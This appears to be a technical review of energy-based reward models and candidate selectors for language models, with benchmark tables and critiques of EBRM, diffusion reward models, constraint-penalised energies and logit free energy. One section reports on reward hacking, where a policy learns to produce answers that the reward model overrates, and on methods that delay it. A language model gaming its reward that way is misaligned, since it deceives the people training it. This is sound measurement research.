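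Lochab and Zhang argue that EBRM captures uncertainty about preferences. They say that similar embeddings on open-ended tasks correspond to a variety of valid rewards, so the network learns a broader distribution. They tested this on preferred answers from one subset of each RewardBench category and found an average variance of 3.14 for chat, 1.86 for safety, 1.58 for reasoning and 1.18 for the harder chat questions. The added noise alone accounts for about 1.2 of each figure. The rest depends on how closely the network fits the base model's scores, since the training data contain no repeated ratings of the same answer that could reveal disagreement between people.

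### Accuracy on two benchmarks

The Reward Model Benchmark (RMB) tests harmlessness and helpfulness. Its average covers pairwise accuracy on both and accuracy at picking the best of several answers. The two RMB columns before the average show only pairwise accuracy. RewardBench uses only pairs. The ensembles in the table combine three separately trained 44M reward models by taking their mean reward, their lowest reward, or the mean minus 0.1 times the variance.

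| Scorer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | RMB average | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 44M | 52.14 | 48.64 | 42.66 | 81.01 | 31.03 | 40.89 | 67.47 | 55.10 |
| Ensemble, mean | 52.41 | 48.29 | 41.89 | 82.96 | 31.69 | 41.12 | 64.45 | 55.06 |
| Ensemble, lowest | 53.48 | 45.41 | 41.11 | 82.40 | 31.91 | 41.77 | 63.75 | 54.96 |
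| Ensemble, variance penalty | 52.86 | 47.15 | 41.61 | 82.96 | 31.47 | 41.17 | 65.32 | 55.23 |
| EBRM | 58.11 | 52.97 | 45.98 | 78.21 | 35.53 | 42.43 | 68.47 | 56.16 |

EBRM has the best average on both benchmarks. Its largest gain is 5.97 points on harmlessness pairs, or about 420 of 7,064 pairs, which is far more than sampling error would produce. On RMB's best-of-N tasks, the gain is 2.64 points for harmlessness but only 0.33 for helpfulness.

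RewardBench gives weaker evidence because the base model scores well below chance on chat-hard and safety. *RewardBench 2* (2025) puts the random baseline for benchmarks with two answers per prompt at 50%. Reversing the base model's preferences would raise its chat-hard score from 31% to 69%, and random errors also improve accuracy when a scorer is below chance. EBRM's scores on chat, chat-hard and safety all move towards 50%. Replacing the base model's choices with coin flips on 9%, 24% and 17% of those pairs, respectively, would produce the same changes. Random errors can't explain the rise in reasoning or the gain on harmlessness, where the base model was already slightly above chance.

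Lochab and Zhang suggest that chat accuracy falls because acceptable chat answers differ mostly in style, so the model gets few clear distinctions to learn from. They note that other reward models with distributional heads have shown a similar drop.

They also tested three larger base models:

| Base model | RMB, base | RMB, EBRM | RewardBench, base | RewardBench, EBRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 44M | 42.66 | 45.98 | 55.10 | 56.16 |
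| Pythia, 1.3B | 38.77 | 41.12 | 58.18 | 59.13 |
| Pythia, 2.6B | 40.13 | 42.63 | 57.02 | 58.22 |
| Skywork, 8B | 66.69 | 66.86 | 93.14 | 93.43 |

The 1.3B and 2.6B models show the same pattern as the smallest one. Scores on chat, chat-hard and safety move towards 50%, reasoning rises by about 0.2 points, and accuracy on harmlessness pairs rises by 2.4 and 1.8 points.

With Skywork, a much stronger reward model, the gains almost vanish. On RewardBench, nearly all of the improvement comes from chat-hard, where it amounts to about five of 456 pairs. Lochab and Zhang also trained for two passes over the data for RewardBench but only one for RMB, and used a different step size in the search for each benchmark. Such choices could easily produce a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

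For Skywork, the search always started at a random point between −1 and 1, rather than at the base reward, after the team had rescaled the rewards to between −4 and 4. The search still reproduced the base model's accuracy almost exactly. A well-fitted energy should do this, which leaves little room for improvement over the base model. Skywork's RMB average of 66.69 left many errors to fix, even though a strong base model has fewer of them.

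### Fifty steps for one number

Scoring the RewardBench test set took 21.9 seconds with the 44M base model, 42.5 seconds with EBRM and 64.6 seconds with the ensemble of three reward models. Training EBRM's energy network took less than eight minutes. The network has only about 1 million parameters, but it nearly doubled the scoring time, presumably because its 50 steps have to run one after another.

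Because r is a single variable, the program could minimise the energy more easily by computing it at 200 values of r in a single batch and keeping the value with the lowest energy. This would avoid both the sequential steps and the random starting points, but it would not work for a search over whole answers.

### Reward hacking comes later

A reward model's errors are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning than in reranking, because during training the language model tends to learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe its usual sign, which is that the training reward and the score from a stronger "gold" reward model diverge as training continues.

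Lochab and Zhang trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the 44M reward model with and without the energy layer. They ran each method with KL penalties of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. The gold model was the 7B model that had labeled the AlpacaFarm pairs.

EBRM reached the highest gold scores at all three settings, and its gold score began to fall later than those of the other methods, so the energy layer delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At a penalty of 0.1, the gap between the methods narrowed. These results come from one small reward model and one gold model, and the gains measure closeness to the gold model's scores rather than to human judgments.

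The ensembles that used the lowest reward or a variance penalty did poorly and showed reward hacking early. This is surprising, because Coste and colleagues, whose set-up Lochab and Zhang followed, had found that such pessimistic rules reduce reward hacking. The ensembles had only three reward models, which may partly explain the difference. By a formula in Hahami and colleagues, the relative error of a variance estimated from K reward models is √(2 / (K − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 100% for three. They add that the lowest-reward rule discards all the other scores, which would explain reports that it can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike. An ensemble of three is therefore a weak baseline for judging how much uncertainty estimates can help.

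EBRM's own uncertainty plays no direct part in these runs, since PPO receives only the position of the minimum. Hahami and colleagues derive what a cautious learner should use instead when the reward is uncertain:

effective reward = −β log (the average of exp(−r/β) over p(r | x, y))

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, this equals μ − v/(2β). The formula approaches the mean for large β and the lowest possible reward for small β, so it includes the three ensemble rules as limits or approximations. If two answers both have a mean reward of 2 but variances of 3.14 and 1.18, their effective rewards at β = 1 are 0.43 and 1.41, while EBRM would give both a 2. If β equals the KL penalty of 0.1, the formula subtracts 15.7 and 5.9 from the means. Corrections that large would overwhelm the rewards unless the variances were accurate, and Hahami and colleagues call calibration essential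 at this setting. Lochab and Zhang don't test whether EBRM's variances are calibrated.

### Energy, filtering, noise or starting point

In their ablations, Lochab and Zhang varied the spread of the negatives, the amount of noise on the positives, and the filtering. Raising the negatives' standard deviation from 1.5 to 3.5 steadily improved chat accuracy. More noise on the positives also helped chat, but too much hurt safety and chat-hard. They ran both tests on RewardBench, which also provides half of the main results, so the RMB gains are more convincing.

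Filtering was tested only in reinforcement learning. Without filtering, EBRM still did reasonably well, but its gold scores were lower when the KL penalty was weak. At a penalty of 0.1, the filter made little difference. Filtering therefore helps but probably isn't the main source of the gain.

The starting rule affects many answers, but none of the ablations isolates it. The 44M model's rewards have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so if they are roughly normal, about 40% lie outside the range from −2 to 2. For the 1.3B model, whose standard deviation is 4.09, the share is over 60%. In best-of-N, the highest-scoring candidates are the most likely to be outside the range.

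With the ideal energy, the starting point wouldn't matter. Each step would cover about 41% of the remaining distance, so a search that started at 1 would come within 0.04 of a base reward of 8 after ten steps. The trained network behaved differently in five of the paper's examples, which were chosen to illustrate overrated answers. Lochab and Zhang report that the rejected answers went from base rewards between 7.5 and 10.6 to refined rewards between 0.5 and 2.6, while the preferred answers went from between 3.5 and 8.7 to between 3.1 and 7.2. All ten base rewards were above 2, so under the stated rule all ten searches began at random points between −2 and 2. The searches for the preferred answers moved most of the way to the base reward, while those for the rejected answers ended in the starting range or just above it.

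In one example about air travel in Africa, the base rewards were almost equal, at 8.65 for the preferred answer and 8.73 for the other. After refinement, they were 7.22 and 2.60. The wider gap may reflect a real difference between the embeddings, or one search may have stalled. Repeating the searches from several random starting points would show which.

A stalled search could still be useful. If the energy is nearly flat for unfamiliar answers, those answers get ordinary rewards instead of extreme ones, so a language model gains little by producing them. This would explain why reward hacking came later. The paper's training pseudocode includes only the rewards of preferred answers, although the dataset also contains rejected ones. If the code follows the pseudocode, the network trains on fewer answers that resemble rejected ones, and the search is more likely to stall on them.

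But much of this benefit might not require an energy. Suppose a refusal has a base reward of 1.5 and a harmful answer has 6. Replacing the 6 with a random number between −2 and 2 ranks the refusal first seven times out of eight. The same replacement would usually rank the pair wrongly if the good answer had the 6, so its overall effect depends on which answers get extreme rewards. Lochab and Zhang didn't test random replacement, or the even simpler control for reinforcement learning of capping the base reward at 2.

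The EBRM experiments also omit a plain regression head trained on the filtered data. A linear head would just recover w and reproduce the base model. A small network with the same layers and dropout as EBRM, trained by least squares to predict the base reward from the embedding, would be a more useful comparison. Its target would be w·e, as it is for the ideal energy, but it would need no negatives and no search. If it matched EBRM's accuracy, the gain would come from smoothing. Another option is to retrain the scalar head on the filtered pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, which would use the preference labels directly.

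Ordinary reward models can also become more robust without an energy layer. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to Bradley-Terry training that pushes the rewards in each batch to sum to zero, which discourages extreme values. At the 8B scale, the resulting reward models beat the previous best by more than 5% on complex preference tasks. Reinforcement learning with such a model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, by 7% while shortening the answers by 40%. These results come from larger models and different data, so they can't be used to rank the two methods, but they make it plausible that EBRM's gains also come from controlling extreme rewards.

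### Other ways to predict a distribution of rewards

A survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), divides uncertainty-aware reward models into those that output a distribution and Bayesian ones, which learn a distribution over their weights. Many kinds of output head can represent a distribution over a single number without an unknown partition function, for example by outputting a mean and a variance, probabilities for a set of bins, or a list of quantiles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses quantiles to stabilise reinforcement learning, with the median as the reward and a calibrated interval as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates uncertainty-aware reward models on both their accuracy and the calibration of their confidence bounds.

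The method closest to EBRM in design is the Diffusion Reward Model (DRM). In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also freeze a trained reward model and put a small network on top of its embeddings, with 12 million parameters compared with the reward model's 7.5 billion. The network turns random noise into a reward in ten steps. DRM samples 32 rewards this way and normally returns their mean. Unlike EBRM, DRM learns from new labels, so its ideal output isn't just the old model's reward. One version uses 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence.

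DRM averages 66.2 across six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, a reward model with an ordinary head trained on the same ratings, and 64.3 for the frozen model's original scalar head. Much of the lead comes from RMB, where the scores may not be comparable. DRM's RMB score covers only pairs, while the baselines' scores, many of them copied from another paper, may also include best-of-N tasks. Without RMB, DRM leads ArmoRM by 2.0 points and the original head by 0.8. DRM's overall average had a standard deviation of only 0.18 across ten random seeds. Lochab and Zhang don't report this figure for EBRM, though its search can also start at random. Wang and colleagues don't include EBRM among their baselines.

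DRM takes 1.63 times as long as the original scalar model. Drawing 32 rewards takes hardly longer than drawing one because the draws run in parallel, but halving the number of steps halves the head's time. EBRM's 50 sequential steps probably slow it down in the same way, and evaluating a grid of reward values instead would avoid this.

With real ratings, the predicted spread reflects human disagreement to some extent. Wang and colleagues compared DRM's samples with repeated human ratings of helpfulness. The samples formed separate clusters for 38% of the answers on which raters roughly agreed, and for 63% of the answers that received both low and high ratings.

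The spread adds little to selection, though. Ranking 32 candidates by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, instead of by the mean alone, raised accuracy from 57.64% to 57.80%. In reinforcement learning with only DRM's mean as the reward, the tuned language model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 when the reward came from the original scalar head.

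## A learned energy combined with exact constraint checks

A small network that reads a travel plan may notice a missing hotel, but it adds up prices badly, and a few lines of code do that exactly. Manchingal and colleagues therefore built their distributional energy model as a sum of two energies:

E(x, y) = μ(x, y) + λ × C(x, y)

Here μ is the average energy from five trained scorers, C is a sum of penalties computed by ordinary code, and λ is the weight on those penalties. The system uses the standard deviation of the five energies to decide whether to accept its choice, request new candidates or give no answer.

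### A budget penalty that reverses the ranking

One request in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip planning, is for a three-day solo trip from Las Vegas to Denver on a budget of $1,600. Suppose the pool contains these two plans, with made-up costs and energies:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2,000 | $1,520 |
| Energies from the five scorers | −1.6, −1.4, −1.2, −1.0, −0.8 | −1.1, −1.0, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 |
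| Learned energy μ | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Spread | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Budget penalty C | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total with λ = 2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

The budget penalty is the excess divided by the budget, 400 / 1,600 = 0.25. The learned energy alone favours plan A, but the total favours plan B. The learned energies differ by 0.3 and the penalties by 0.25, so any λ above 1.2 would reverse the ranking. Manchingal and colleagues used λ = 2 for TravelPlanner. They give each penalty its own weight but don't report the values, so the example sets each weight to 1.

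Four more penalties cover journeys with no valid transport in the benchmark's database, missing meals or accommodation, unmet preferences, and repeated places. A plan that the program can't parse gets an infinite penalty.

The five scorers share a frozen pretrained encoder, ModernBERT-base, which has 149 million parameters. Each scorer adds its own low-rank adapter (small matrices that modify some of the encoder's weights) and head, which together have about 3% as many parameters as the encoder. The adapters differ in size and in which weights they modify, and each trains on a random 80% of the problems. Like EORM, the scorers train with a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate.

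The system accepts its choice if the spread is at most 0.8 and the penalty is zero. If the choice breaks a constraint or the spread is above 0.8, the system sends feedback to a language model, which writes eight more candidates, and then picks from the enlarged pool. If the spread is above 1.5, it abstains. In the example, it accepts plan B.

### 32 candidates from four generators

Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-OSS 20B each wrote eight candidates per problem. The other benchmarks were GSM8K, MuSR (questions about long stories, such as murder mysteries), TACO (competitive programming) and Knights and Knaves (puzzles about truth-tellers and liars). Only TravelPlanner and Knights and Knaves have a constraint term, so the system ranks by μ alone on the rest.

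The TravelPlanner column gives the mean violation score (lower is better), which averages eight checks, each scored from 0 to 1. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Selector | GSM8K | MuSR | TACO | Knights and Knaves | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 92.7 | 56.3 | 46.6 | 58.7 | 0.231 |
| Majority vote | 97.3 | 64.4 | 36.4 | 56.4 | 0.096 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 82.1 | 62.3 | 70.5 | 96.4 | 0.114* |
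| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 99.2* | 73.5 | 73.9 | 99.9 | 0.084* |
| Distributional energy model | 97.0 | 67.7 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 0.046 |
| Oracle | 98.5 | 86.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.028 |

The scores with asterisks are not comparable with the rest of their columns. The judge chose from an easier GSM8K pool, where the oracle accuracy was 99.2%, and the two marked TravelPlanner scores come from only 20 of the 50 test problems. The 90.7% that Manchingal and colleagues list for EORM on GSM8K comes from Jiang and colleagues, who had EORM choose among 256 solutions by Llama 3. A random choice from the new pool scores 92.7%, so we can't tell from these two numbers which scorer is better.

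The Skywork result on GSM8K also looks wrong. Only a third of the GSM8K training problems had any incorrect candidate. If the test problems are similar, Skywork picked an incorrect candidate on more than half of the problems that had one, which suggests that the team ran it incorrectly.

On MuSR, the energy model's lead over majority vote amounts to about five of 151 problems. The paper's ablation tables give 66.9% and 65.6% for what appears to be the same set-up, so the lead could be smaller. The judge did clearly better, at a cost of 32 calls to a frontier model per problem. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.0% when it simply answered each question once.)

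Scoring 32 candidates with five adapters takes 160 forward passes because each adapter changes the encoder's internal computation, although Manchingal and colleagues describe their method as needing a single pass. The encoder is 54 times smaller than the 8B reward model, but with five passes per candidate, the ensemble reduces computation only by a factor of about 11.

Manchingal and colleagues report an important baseline, using only Gemma's answers, just for TACO. A random Gemma solution there was correct 89.8% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the energy model's choice. On the training problems for the other benchmarks, Gemma's candidates were correct 96.7% of the time on GSM8K, 66.7% on MuSR and 99.9% on Knights and Knaves. These rates are very close to the energy model's test results, although Gemma may do worse on the test problems.

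### Travel plans chosen by the penalties alone

TravelPlanner is the best test of adding energies because Manchingal and colleagues also ranked the plans by each term alone. These are the mean violations by type:

| Violation | Constraint term | Learned term | Sum | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.012 | 0.176 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Missing entries | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Invented places | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
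| Invalid transport | 0.003 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.000 |
| Unmet preferences | 0.187 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.180 |
| Repeated places | 0.080 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Overall score | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.028 |

The learned term is good at detecting gaps, invented places and repetition. It is poor at budgets, where its choices score 0.176 and random choices score 0.238. Adding the constraint term's penalties mostly fixes this, but the constraint term alone scores better overall than the sum, which beats it only on repeated places.

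The difference in scale between the two terms may explain part of this. In the paper's plot of 1,487 plans, learned energies run from about −4 to 2 and constraint violations from 0 to 0.5. With λ = 2, the largest violation adds only 1 to the total energy, so a plan that violates constraints can still be selected if its learned energy is very low. The same plan ranked first on both terms in only 2% of problems, and in 28% the plan with the lowest sum ranked first on neither.

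Knights and Knaves shows the risk of a finite penalty more directly. The checker tests whether an answer is consistent with every character's statement. Across all 34,120 candidates examined, it gave a penalty of zero to the correct answers and no others. Every test puzzle had at least one correct candidate, so ranking by the penalty alone would have solved all 700. Ranking by the sum of the penalty and the learned energy solved 699. On the remaining puzzle, the learned energy outweighed the penalty on a wrong answer, and that answer ranked first.

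Exact checks can instead filter out the candidates that fail, and the learned energy then ranks the rest. If no candidate passes, the system can take those with the lowest penalty and use the learned energy to break ties. This rule is the limit of the sum as λ grows without bound. Manchingal and colleagues don't report results for it on TravelPlanner. The plans it selects there would have the same total penalty as those selected by the constraint term alone, and might repeat fewer places.

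The TravelPlanner score favours the constraint term, because many of the checks used to choose the plans are also used to grade them. The checks also supply the learned term's training labels, since the eight plans with the fewest violations in each pool of 32 are labelled correct. The learned term therefore largely approximates the checker and has little opportunity to learn qualities that the checks miss.

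Some evidence suggests that it learned such qualities anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 rated plans from 1 to 5, giving the sum's choices an average of 3.86 and the oracle's 3.67. Manchingal and colleagues don't report a rating for plans chosen by the constraint term alone, which would be the relevant comparison.

Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, combined vetoes with a weighted sum. Their system removes candidates that fail basic checks, such as code that doesn't run, and scores the rest by a weighted sum of logarithms. With the sign flipped, each logarithm is an energy, so this too is a sum of energies. On 150 LiveCodeBench programming problems with eight candidates each, they measured the share of hidden tests that the chosen program passed:

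| Generator | First sample | Equal weights | Weights set by a language model | Test pass rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.481 | 0.643 | 0.656 | 0.676 |
| Codestral 22B | 0.380 | 0.568 | 0.587 | 0.601 |

Selection helped a lot, but adding scores for complexity and code quality to the test pass rate made selection slightly worse. On CWEval, where code must be both correct and secure, the sum beat each score used alone. Adding energies can therefore help when each term provides information that the others lack. Even on CWEval, fitting the weights to the data put almost all the weight on the pass rates, and equal weights did about as well as weights chosen for each task. Ramesh and Huang attribute the gains to the hard checks and to comparing several candidates.

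### The same sum with a reward model

If the learned energy μ is −r, where r is a reward model's score, the total energy is −(r − λC), so any reward model can use the same constraint checks. Manchingal and colleagues compare their learned energy plus constraint penalties with Skywork's reward alone, so they don't test whether Skywork with the same penalties would do as well on TravelPlanner.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sum but doesn't call it an energy. It adds ArmoRM's reward to scores for factual accuracy and for following instructions, each with a weight of 1. To score instruction following, a language model extracts the hard constraints, such as a word limit, and writes Python code to check them, so the check is exact only if the code is correct.

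They tested it on pairs of answers in which one satisfied every constraint and the other broke at least one. On the hardest pairs, where the worse answer broke exactly one, accuracy rose from 59.5% with ArmoRM alone to 78.0% with the full system. As a control, they replaced the instruction checker with a direct score from GPT-4o mini, and accuracy over all the pairs fell from 75.5% to 60.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from running the checks, and little came from adding a second model's score.

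Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of sum. *AutoRule* (2025) adds a reward model's score to the share of rules an answer satisfies and subtracts the usual KL penalty. A language model judges whether each rule is met, so these checks can be wrong too.

### Disagreement between the adapters

The ensemble did little to improve accuracy. With one, three and five adapters, the system scored 97.2%, 97.0% and 97.0% on GSM8K, and 66.9%, 64.9% and 66.9% on MuSR. On TravelPlanner, the share of plans with no violations rose from 24% with one adapter to 28% with three or five, a difference of two plans. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge the small effect and justify the ensemble by its uncertainty estimates.

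A useful spread should be wider when the system's selection is wrong. The AUROC below is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong selection has a wider spread than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 means no signal. The energy gap is the mean energy of incorrect candidates minus that of correct ones. The last two columns give accuracy before and after dropping the 40% of problems with the widest spread. For TravelPlanner, they count only plans with no violations as correct.

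| Benchmark | Energy gap | AUROC of the spread | All problems | After dropping 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.76 | 0.54 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| MuSR | 0.19 | 0.44 | 66.9 | 64.4 |
| TravelPlanner | 2.00 | 0.62 | 28.0 | 36.7 |
| TACO | 2.49 | 0.51 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Knights and Knaves | 9.00 | 0.87 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The AUROC of 0.87 for Knights and Knaves is based on a single wrong selection, whose spread was wider than that of about 87% of the correct ones. TravelPlanner has only 14 successes in 50 problems, so its result is uncertain too. On MuSR, where a third of the system's answers were wrong, the spread didn't help identify them. It was slightly narrower for wrong answers, but an AUROC of 0.44 on 151 problems is within sampling error of 0.5.

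One reason may be that the spread includes differences between scorers that don't affect how they rank candidates. Pairwise training leaves an arbitrary constant in the energies for each prompt, and separately trained scorers can have different constants. Suppose five scorers give one candidate energies of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. All five prefer the first candidate by 1, yet its spread is 1.41, wide enough to trigger regeneration. The spread of the difference between the two candidates' energies would be zero, because subtracting one energy from the other removes each scorer's constant.

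*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports a similar problem with raw scores. When ten reward models trained under identical conditions scored the same preferred answer, the median variance of their scores was 3.81 on chat and 5.14 on safety. Constant offsets between the models could explain part of that variance. Their estimates of the score difference between two answers still varied, but much less on reasoning tasks.

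Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the scale of the energies. On MuSR, the energies of correct and incorrect candidates differed by only 0.19 on average, so every spread stayed below 0.8 and the system never generated new candidates. On Knights and Knaves, the gap was 9.00 and the average spread was 0.93. With a threshold of 0.5, the system sent all 700 puzzles back for regeneration, although it had already solved 699.

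Regeneration improved only one of the configurations tested. On TravelPlanner with candidates from Qwen alone, the pass rate rose from 74% to 80%, or three more plans out of 50. The pass mark must have been lenient, because only 8% of the plans chosen from Qwen's pool had no violations. Feedback such as "over budget by $400" identifies what the language model needs to change. On GSM8K, regeneration lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 91.4%, which Manchingal and colleagues attribute to feedback that made Qwen less confident in answers it had memorised.

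On TACO, an early version of the scorer fell from 92.0% to 2.3% after regeneration. Manchingal and colleagues say that poor new candidates disrupted the energy ranking, but that can't be the cause, because each candidate's energy is computed separately and the system adopted none of the new ones. The system may have abstained on nearly every problem, with abstentions counted as failures, or the program may have had a bug.

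Adapter ensembles don't depend on the energy formulation either. *RewardUQ* covers ENS-LoRA, which trains several low-rank adapters with linear reward heads and uses them to estimate both the reward and its uncertainty. Earlier results with reward model ensembles were also mixed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), disagreement among ensemble members moderately predicted errors on synthetic data, but using it to choose which real examples to label brought no significant improvement.

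Disagreement may be more useful on unusual text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and a stronger reward model's score. It was −0.05 on a language model's ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers generated to provoke high disagreement. Reranking usually deals with ordinary answers, so the weaker correlation applies.

### Gemma's code and everyone else's

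A scorer trained on several generators may learn to recognise which one wrote a solution, and the EORM results did not show how much this happens. Manchingal and colleagues found direct evidence of this shortcut on TACO. In the training data, 84.6% of Gemma's programs were correct, compared with 25.8% for GPT-OSS, 16.9% for Qwen and 10.5% for Llama. The scorer chose a Gemma program for 83 of 88 test problems. Correct programs from Gemma had an average energy of −4.47, while correct programs from Llama averaged 2.20.

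To test whether style caused the difference, the team took correct Gemma solutions to 40 problems and had the other three models rewrite them in their own style, keeping the algorithm, logic and variable names. The team ran the rewritten programs to confirm they still worked. The energy rose by 2.66 on average for Llama's versions, 2.20 for GPT-OSS's and 0.97 for Qwen's.

A network can easily learn the shortcut. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chatbots had written an answer, a task where chance accuracy is 20%. A fine-tuned BERT, an encoder from 2018, reached 91.1% accuracy, and a larger embedding model reached 97.1%. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so standardising the format would not remove the shortcut. Texts that one model had produced with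 different sampling settings were hard to tell apart, which supports training on pairs from the same generator.

Manchingal and colleagues repaired their scorer by retraining only the five heads, with up to 396 examples for each combination of generator and label. In this balanced data, the generator no longer predicted correctness. Gemma's share of the selections fell from 94% to 34%, and the energy gap between generators' correct programs fell from 6.67 to 0.34. Accuracy also fell, from 92.0% to 88.6%, a difference of three problems, although the paper's abstract and conclusion describe the fix as having no downside or simply as a mitigation. The repaired scorer may still be preferable with a new generator, because sensitivity to Gemma's style would be useless there.

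On the other four benchmarks, Manchingal and colleagues found no sign of the shortcut, because the system chose each generator about equally often and gave their correct answers similar energies. But an unbiased scorer should choose better generators more often. On Knights and Knaves, about 99% of Gemma's and GPT-OSS's training answers were correct, compared with 19.7% of Qwen's and 11.7% of Llama's. A scorer that chose at random among the correct answers would take about 9% from Qwen and 5% from Llama, but the reported share was 28% for each.

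TravelPlanner has the same oddity. Gemma wrote about two thirds of the best plans in the training pools but only 26% of the selected ones. The scorer may favour correct answers from weak generators. Alternatively, the analysis may have matched candidates to the wrong generators, perhaps because the program shuffled the pool, which would also produce equal shares and similar energies.

Training on one generator avoids the shortcut. A scorer trained only on Qwen's MuSR answers reached 69.5% on the mixed pool, slightly more than the 67.7% reached by the scorer trained on all four generators. It reached 53.6% on a pool of Qwen's answers alone. The gain from using four generators on MuSR therefore seems to come from better candidates at test time, not from more varied training data. On GSM8K, the scorer trained on Qwen reached only 90.5% on the mixed pool, below the 92.7% from choosing an answer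 at random.

### Scorers on tasks they never trained for

Manchingal and colleagues also tested each scorer on the other benchmarks and on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The rows for majority vote and random choice come from the transfer experiment and differ slightly from those in the main results.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MuSR | Knights and Knaves | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0 | 64.9 | 92.4 | 65.6 |
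| MuSR | 93.9 | 67.7 | 89.0 | 67.6 |
| TravelPlanner | 93.1 | 60.9 | 33.5 | 67.2 |
| TACO | 92.5 | 58.9 | 31.1 | 67.4 |
| Knights and Knaves | 94.9 | 64.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 96.1 | 64.4 | 56.4 | 72.6 |
| Random candidate | 91.7 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 68.4 |

The scorer trained on MuSR reached 93.9% on GSM8K without training on any maths, a result highlighted in the paper's abstract. Random choice scored 91.7%, so the scorer added 2.2 points, and majority vote added twice as much with no training. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems transfers to easy ones better than the reverse. But on MuSR, where there was far more room for improvement, the GSM8K scorer beat random choice by 11.9 points and came within three points of the scorer trained on MuSR.

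The Knights and Knaves scores may mostly reflect which model wrote the chosen answers. Always choosing an answer by Gemma or GPT-OSS would score about 99%, and always choosing one by Qwen or Llama would score about 16%. A preference for one pair's style or the other's could therefore explain both the GSM8K scorer's 92.4% and the TACO scorer's 31.1%.

On MATH-500, none of the scorers beat a random choice. The GSM8K scorer got 65.6%, which is 14 fewer correct answers out of 500 than random choice and 35 fewer than majority vote. Manchingal and colleagues think this scorer had learned the format of GSM8K solutions, which mark the final answer differently from MATH solutions. The Knights and Knaves scorer got 0.0%, which is almost certainly an error in the evaluation. Random choice was correct 68.4% of the time, so some problems should have had only correct candidates, and no scorer can get those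 wrong.

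## Energies read from a language model's own logits

All the scorers described so far need their own training run. Some recent methods avoid this by using the logits that a language model already computes for every token in its vocabulary each time it chooses the next one. They treat these logits as energies and use them to flag likely errors.

### Free energy from a trained classifier

An ordinary classifier with K classes gives an input x the logits f₁ to f_K. With E(x, k) = −f_k, its softmax is a Boltzmann distribution over the classes, and the free energy is minus the logarithm of the partition function:

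F(x) = −log (the sum of exp(f_j) over all K classes)

Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a free energy of −5.07, slightly below −5, the lowest of the three energies. The free energy describes the input as a whole and is very low when at least one class has a very high logit.

In 2019, Grathwohl and colleagues proposed reading exp(−F(x)) as an unnormalised probability of the input, and trained classifiers that also modelled their inputs. In 2020, Liu and colleagues used the free energy to detect inputs unlike the training data, which tend to have lower logits. *Softmax is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. A trained network gave its top class a probability of 1.0 on an easy image and 0.998 on a hard one, where the true class ranked 27th. The free energies were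 much further apart, at −32.49 for the easy image and −14.08 for the hard one.

The probabilities may look so similar partly because of rounding, and a threshold of 0.999 might also separate the two images. Still, the free energy had some practical value when Akhavan Attar and colleagues used it to adjust prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability. With one standard method on CIFAR-100, the average list shrank from 25.8 to 22.9 labels at a probability of 99%, but hardly changed at 90%.

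Cross-entropy training doesn't determine the free energy, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. For example, adding 10 to each of the logits 5, 2 and 1 leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged but lowers the free energy from −5.07 to −15.07.

The shift can also differ between inputs. If the last layer computes f_k = w_k·h from the final hidden state h, adding one vector u to every w_k adds u·h to all the logits. The new classifier makes exactly the same predictions, but its free energies may rank the inputs differently. Akhavan Attar and colleagues prove that the free energy tracks the negative log-density that the classifier implies. But they define that density from the free energy, so the proof doesn't show that the density matches how common the inputs are.

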